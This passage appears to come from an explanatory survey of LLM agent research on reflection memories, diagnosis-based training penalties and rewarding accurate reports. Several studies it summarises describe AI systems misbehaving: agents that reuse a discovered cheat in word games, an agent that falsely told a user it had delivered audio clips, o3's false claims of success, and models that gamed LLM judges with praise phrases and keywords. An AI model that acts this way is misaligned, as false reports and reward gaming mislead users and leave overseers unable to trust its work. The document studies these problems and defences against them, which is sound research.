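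A high rate doesn't prove that a memory is false, because an agent could keep repeating a correct lesson. So the researchers also checked whether each reflection named the object that the task was about. In the ALFWorld logs, 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection had frozen memories. None of the 121 reflections in those memories named the right object.

In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The correct instruction was in its context at the start of every attempt, along with the false memory.

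To test whether the memories did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt that had taken it seven and eight attempts with its memory. It failed each of the other 14 tasks ten times in a row, which the researchers attribute to a lack of ability.

In one approach, a program does part of the diagnosis for the model. It searches the log for each action that got the response "Nothing happens" and any action the agent kept repeating. It puts these into the reflection prompt with the original task description, so the model only has to explain the listed failures and write a new plan.

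| Condition | Tasks solved within ten attempts | Reflections that name the object | Average RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no memory | 2 of 16 | (none written) | (none written) |
| GPT-3.5, must quote the failed step itself | 2 of 16 | not given | not given |
| GPT-3.5, program extracts the failures | 3 of 16 | 86% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary Reflexion | 2 of 16 | 100% | 0.53 |

The program nearly eliminated the repetition but led to only one more solved task than having no memory. The rise from 0% to 86% is weak evidence of better diagnosis, because the new prompt includes the task description and the model could have copied the object's name from it.

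The 121 reflections come from GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. GPT-4o mini, a later model that is also now old, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections, so better models may no longer misremember the task. But it still solved only the two tasks that GPT-3.5 had solved with no memory, so remembering the task correctly didn't make the agent able to do it.

The study's figures also conflict with part of its account. It reports that ordinary Reflexion solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but it also lists 2 to 14 attempts to solve each task, with fewer than ten for 12 of them. If those counts are right, the agent eventually solved some tasks with a false memory and later failed the same tasks with no memory, so a lack of ability can't be the whole explanation. The strongest evidence that false memories did harm is the two tasks that became easy without memory.

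Dixit and colleagues think agents invent diagnoses because a bare pass or fail doesn't tell them which step was wrong. In the HumanEval logs, where a failed test names the failing case, 4 of 23 memories were frozen, compared with 55 of 67 on WebShop. But shopping and programming differ in many other ways. When the researchers gave the agent the exact error on the four frozen HumanEval problems, it solved two, the same number as before.

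Memory can also lead an agent to keep cheating in a way that has worked before. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played ten word-guessing games in a row with a shared memory and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. They often needed several games to discover this shortcut, but once a model had used it, it almost always did so again.

A safer note for the web-shop agent would separate the evidence from the conclusion. It could quote the search at step 1 and its two results, add that `receipt.py` rounds a price without calling `round`, and mark "search more widely next time" as advice. A later session could then still use the facts if the advice turned out to be wrong.

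### Turning a diagnosis into penalties

Training can also use a diagnosis. Smyth and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, often gives an agent's whole run one score at the end. Training then reinforces a careless step in a successful run as much as a good one.

A common method called GRPO runs each task several times and compares each run's score with the group's average. If all the runs get the same score, as when they all fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that all the runs had the same outcome in 59% to 64% of groups early in ALFWorld training.

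Their method, FAULT, uses the agent's own diagnosis to tell such runs apart. Before the main training, GPT-5.6 Sol labels errors in sample runs, and the agent's model learns to write diagnoses in the same form. Each round of the main training has four stages.

To diagnose a run after it ends, the model reads the trajectory and the outcome and lists its errors. Each entry gives the type of error, the step and an exact quotation from that step. A program throws out any entry whose quotation doesn't appear in that step.

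A statistical model compares successful and failed runs of the same task. Error types that are associated with failure get a weight $w_k$ of up to 1, and the rest get 0. Zhu and colleagues note that this association doesn't prove the errors cause failure.

**Distribute.** If a run of $T$ steps contains $n_k$ errors of type $k$, its total penalty $P$ and the share $\delta_t$ that falls on step $t$ are

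$$P=\min\Big(\lambda\sum_k w_k\frac{n_k}{T},\ \text{cap}\Big),\qquad \delta_t=P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalties and $h_t$ is the total price of the errors at step $t$. For tasks with a simple pass or fail, the cap ensures that a step in a successful run always scores above a step in a failed one.

Training subtracts each step's share from the run's reward, compares the result with the group's average, and adjusts the model. It also compares steps that the agent took in similar situations across the runs.

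Take the first web-shop run, which had six steps and failed. Suppose the diagnosis lists a narrow search at step 1, priced at 1, and a partial test run at step 5, priced at 0.5. With $\lambda = 1.2$, the total penalty is $1.2 \times 1.5/6 = 0.3$, of which 0.2 falls on step 1 and 0.1 on step 5. The edits at steps 3 and 4 get no penalty. (The real method also gives extra weight to the earliest error.)

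FAULT got a usable signal from 95% of the groups in ALFWorld training, compared with 41% for GRPO. These are the results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training method | ALFWorld, tasks solved | WebShop, average score | Search questions, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.8 | 39.7% |
| GRPO, after learning to diagnose | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO, after learning to diagnose | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
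| SEED | 84.3% | 86.2 | 44.4% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

GiGPO compares runs that pass through the same situation, and SEED trains on lessons that a model writes in hindsight. Much of the improvement comes from learning to write diagnoses, which raised GRPO by 22 points on ALFWorld before any penalties were added. The penalties seem to help most on long tasks. On the search questions, which allow at most four steps, FAULT did worse than both methods that started from the same diagnosis training. On WebShop, SEED bought exactly the right product in 74.2% of cases, compared with 71.5% for FAULT.

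The penalties often land on the wrong step. A separate language model marked the decisive step in 300 failed runs, and FAULT's largest penalty fell on that step in 82 of them (27%), compared with 21 for GiGPO. When Zhu and colleagues tested the model's diagnoses before the main training, it placed the main error within two steps of GPT-5.6 Sol's answer 48% of the time, below their target of 60%. Both checks treat a language model's opinion as the right answer, but Shen and colleagues found that such opinions rarely matched the step where an agent's chances of success actually dropped.

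Training may tolerate these errors better than a text memory does, because a misplaced penalty is only one of thousands of small updates, and the size of the penalties depends on real outcomes. With a text memory, the agent carries the whole false reflection into its next attempt. No experiment has compared the two methods using the same diagnoses.

A model that loses reward for every error it lists could learn to list fewer. To prevent this, FAULT never rewards or penalises the text of the diagnosis. But the same weights produce the actions and the diagnoses, so training on one could still change the other. Zhu and colleagues checked 17 versions of the model saved during training and found that it noticed slightly more kinds of error as training went on.

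*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a simpler way to divide the checking of a scientific agent's work. One checker decides whether the agent solved the task, and another marks messages that contain a clear procedural error. If the run succeeded, the marked messages get less credit.

### Rewarding accurate reports

FAULT trains an agent to make fewer mistakes but doesn't train it to report them. A reward may not depend on the report at all, as in a case from *EnvOpt* (2026). An agent had to deliver audio clips, tried to send them before it had permission, and got an error from the tool. In one run it apologised for the error, and in another it told the user that it had delivered the clips. Both runs earned full reward because the checker evaluated only the final state.

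By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking on impossible tasks after o3's false claims, and rewarded it for admitting failure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), some were coding tasks that lacked network access or were far too large. In others, the browsing tool returned only errors, or the user asked about an image that wasn't there.

OpenAI then measured how often each model's answer misrepresented its reasoning or what it had done.

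| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Sample of real conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training, so large gains on them are unsurprising. The last row is better evidence that the honesty carried over, though the two models differ in more than this training. That row also relies on an automatic monitor that reads the models' reasoning, and OpenAI estimates that 81% of its alarms are correct. OpenAI still ran these deception tests on the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Most of the newer GPT-5.6 models' incomplete OverclaimBench reviews were still misleading, so the training didn't solve the problem for long, tedious tasks.

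Some simple algebra suggests why impossible tasks are a convenient place to start. Suppose one grader reads the report and gives 1 point for completed work and $h$ points for an honest admission of failure. If the grader believes a false claim of success with probability $p$, admitting failure pays better than lying only when $h>p$. A grader that is easy to fool therefore needs a high $h$. But a high $h$ also makes giving up attractive. An agent that would succeed with probability $s$ expects $s+(1-s)h$ points if it tries and reports honestly, and $h$ if it gives up at once. Trying is worth only

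$$s+(1-s)h-h=s(1-h)$$

points more, which shrinks towards zero as $h$ approaches 1. On an impossible task $s$ is zero, so a high $h$ discourages nothing.

On ordinary tasks, a developer can avoid the conflict by scoring the report and the outcome separately. A program tests the end state and gives 1 point for success or 0 for failure, regardless of the report. A second checker gives $r$ points if the report accurately states whether the agent succeeded. An honest agent with probability $s$ of success then expects $s+r$ points if it tries and $r$ if it gives up, so trying adds the full $s$ points. A false claim of success can't change the outcome score, and it loses the $r$ points whenever the second checker catches it. OpenAI's confessions follow the same principle.

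The second checker needs the harness's record. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that basing a reward on a logged summary can give an agent credit for work it never did. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) includes a training task on reporting test results honestly. In that task, the easy way to look finished breaks a requirement, and only the record can show the breach.

### Learning to satisfy the checker

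The main objection to all such training is that the model learns whatever earns reward, so if the checker makes mistakes, the model may learn to exploit them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the ideal case with a football referee whose decisions are reviewed after the match by an infallible video system. A referee rewarded for each correct call does best by always judging honestly. If the reviewers sometimes err, the referee may do better by predicting what they will say.

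The Qwen team trained the *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) models to simulate the environments that agents work in. Given a command, for example, they predict what the terminal would print. A language model judged each prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The model being trained learned to put praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

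The inserted phrase reads just like the end of an overconfident report, and it earned reward from the kind of judge a developer might use to score reports. But Qwen-AgentWorld was not reporting on its own work, so the case doesn't show an agent learning to lie about what it did.

The team responded in three ways. For some of the data, a program checked the prediction and gave full credit or none, and this score made up a tenth of the combined reward. The judge also had to sort the content by type and require an exact match wherever only one output was possible, so praise earned nothing there. Finally, the judge received only the predicted output, without the model's reasoning, which could contain more praise.

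Text-based learning has the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improved an agent by rewriting its prompt, without changing the model's weights. The system exploited the judge's bias towards certain keywords by making the agent wrap every explanation in them. The judge was also less reliable than its developers had thought. It agreed with people's labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

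Another approach is to instruct the judge to disregard the model's explanations and assess what the response does, as in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to calculate, before training, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, and a training schedule that avoids this. Its experiments used small models on a synthetic task, code, and school mathematics, so nobody yet knows whether the calculation works for large agents.

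These replies are strongest where a program can look up the answer. If the web-shop agent earns its reward for "all 52 tests pass" only when the pytest entry shows 52 passes on the final code, better wording won't help it. A claim like "I fixed the rounding everywhere" still needs a judge, and an agent trained against that judge may learn which phrases it accepts. A developer can look for this by scoring some reports with a second checker not used in training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second checker's do not, the agent is probably learning to produce reports the judge accepts rather than more accurate ones.
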